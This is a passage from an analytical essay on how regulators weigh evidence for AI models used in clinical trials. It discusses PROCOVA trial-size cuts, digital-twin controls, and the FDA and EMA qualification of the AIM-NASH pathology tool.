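A low rating is reasonable for the 10% cut. At 30%, in a disease with few treatments, medium would be easier to defend. Smith and colleagues support their rating partly by noting that the cuts sponsors are considering would reduce power only slightly. They also use the size of the cut to set the influence rating, so a small cut lowers both ratings. This overlap is partly unavoidable, because their question is about power, and the harm from too little power depends on the size of the shortfall.

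A smaller trial also provides less information about safety, which is not part of their question. If a side effect affects 1 in 300 people, the chance of at least one case in a trial with 500 people on the drug is 81%. With 450 people the chance is 78%, and with 350 it is 69%. Smith and colleagues regard the loss as fairly small until a sponsor removes more than about a quarter of the treated group. A sponsor can avoid this loss by shrinking only the control group, in this example by about 18%.

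The power of a trial also depends on how many participants drop out and how much outcomes vary. Smith and colleagues say the model's influence may be lower if the sponsor is unsure of these figures. Because influence is defined as the model's share of the total uncertainty, it shrinks when other figures are less certain. But this means that a sponsor who plans a trial badly could get a lower risk grade for the same model, even though the trial is more likely to be too small.

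### Similar predictions without a control group

Another paper from Unlearn.AI shows how much the required evidence depends on how the predictions are used. Bertolini and colleagues describe trials without a control group, where the same kind of predictions as in PROCOVA are used to answer a different question, how well the drug works.

PROCOVA doesn't require accurate predictions. If a model predicts twice the true decline for every participant, it still identifies who will decline more than others, and the analysis corrects for the scale. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. If a trial had no control group and compared treated participants with the model's predictions instead, the same model would make an ineffective drug look effective.

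Bertolini and colleagues list three conditions for a fair comparison. The treatment must be well defined, the past data must include people like those in the trial, and researchers must have measured everything that affects both who is in the trial and how patients fare. A sponsor can check the second condition by comparing the two groups, but has to assume the third, because no test on past patients can rule out unmeasured differences. In a randomised trial, chance balances these differences on average.

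A model trained on clinic records could predict clinic patients' outcomes perfectly and still overestimate how badly trial participants would do without the drug, because of placebo effects. Patients in an ordinary clinic know that they aren't receiving a new drug, while trial participants may feel better because they expect to. A sponsor would therefore need an argument about how the two groups differ, as well as good test results.

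### Whether the grade came before the evidence

| | AIM-NASH | PROCOVA in Alzheimer's disease | Digital twins as the only controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | High in practice | Rises with the size of the cut | High |
| Consequence | High | Low for small cuts, arguably medium for large ones | High if the result supports approval |
| Main evidence | 1,501 biopsies | A phase 2 trial and three older control groups | Retrospective tests on two completed trials |
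| Regulators' conclusion | Both agencies qualified the tool | None on this hypothetical trial | None on these tests |

In the FDA's framework, the risk grade comes first and determines what evidence is needed. AIM-NASH did not follow this order. PathAI first met the FDA about the tool in January 2020, five years before the draft guidance, and had submitted its evidence to the EMA by June 2023. It justified its acceptance criterion, a kappa margin of 0.1, by the bands statisticians use to describe kappas and by how much pairs of pathologists typically vary, rather than by a risk grade. Nobody calculated how many patients would be wrongly counted as improved if the kappa were 0.1 lower, or how that would affect a trial's result.

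In the Alzheimer's example, the test evidence influenced the model's risk grade. The developers had finished the model before anyone thought of using it to shrink a phase 3 trial. Smith and colleagues then looked at its test results and chose a reduction in trial size small enough to keep the risk low. This is a sensible use of existing evidence, and it resembles the knee-implant study, in which researchers worked out the highest risk their tests could support. But it doesn't show whether grading a model's risk before testing it leads sponsors to test it more thoroughly.

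Smith and colleagues note that the EMA qualified PROCOVA as a method in September 2022. Even so, the EMA describes its later AIM-NASH opinion as the first on a method based on AI.

Accepted tools show little about what regulators would reject. The FDA doesn't break down its count of drug submissions with AI components by outcome, so outsiders can't tell from it how many models reviewers rejected, or why. Companies also have little reason to publish their failures.

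A regulator can also reject part of a proposal and still accept the tool. In the title of its *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)*, PathAI proposed the model's scores to the FDA as a "surrogate endpoint", a measurement that stands in for how patients feel or how long they live. The FDA eventually qualified the tool as an aid for pathologists. The change could reflect the FDA's objections, the company's second thoughts or just clearer wording.

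AIM-NASH's missed targets are the most useful evidence of what regulators will tolerate. Besides the shortfalls in the highlights and the repeat scans, the tool missed the 0.1 margin when PathAI tested how well it separated the two mildest fibrosis stages from the rest. The EMA still qualified it, after it passed the main test on all four scores. A company planning a similar tool can infer that missing a few secondary targets need not prevent qualification, but not how poor the main result would have to be for the EMA to refuse.
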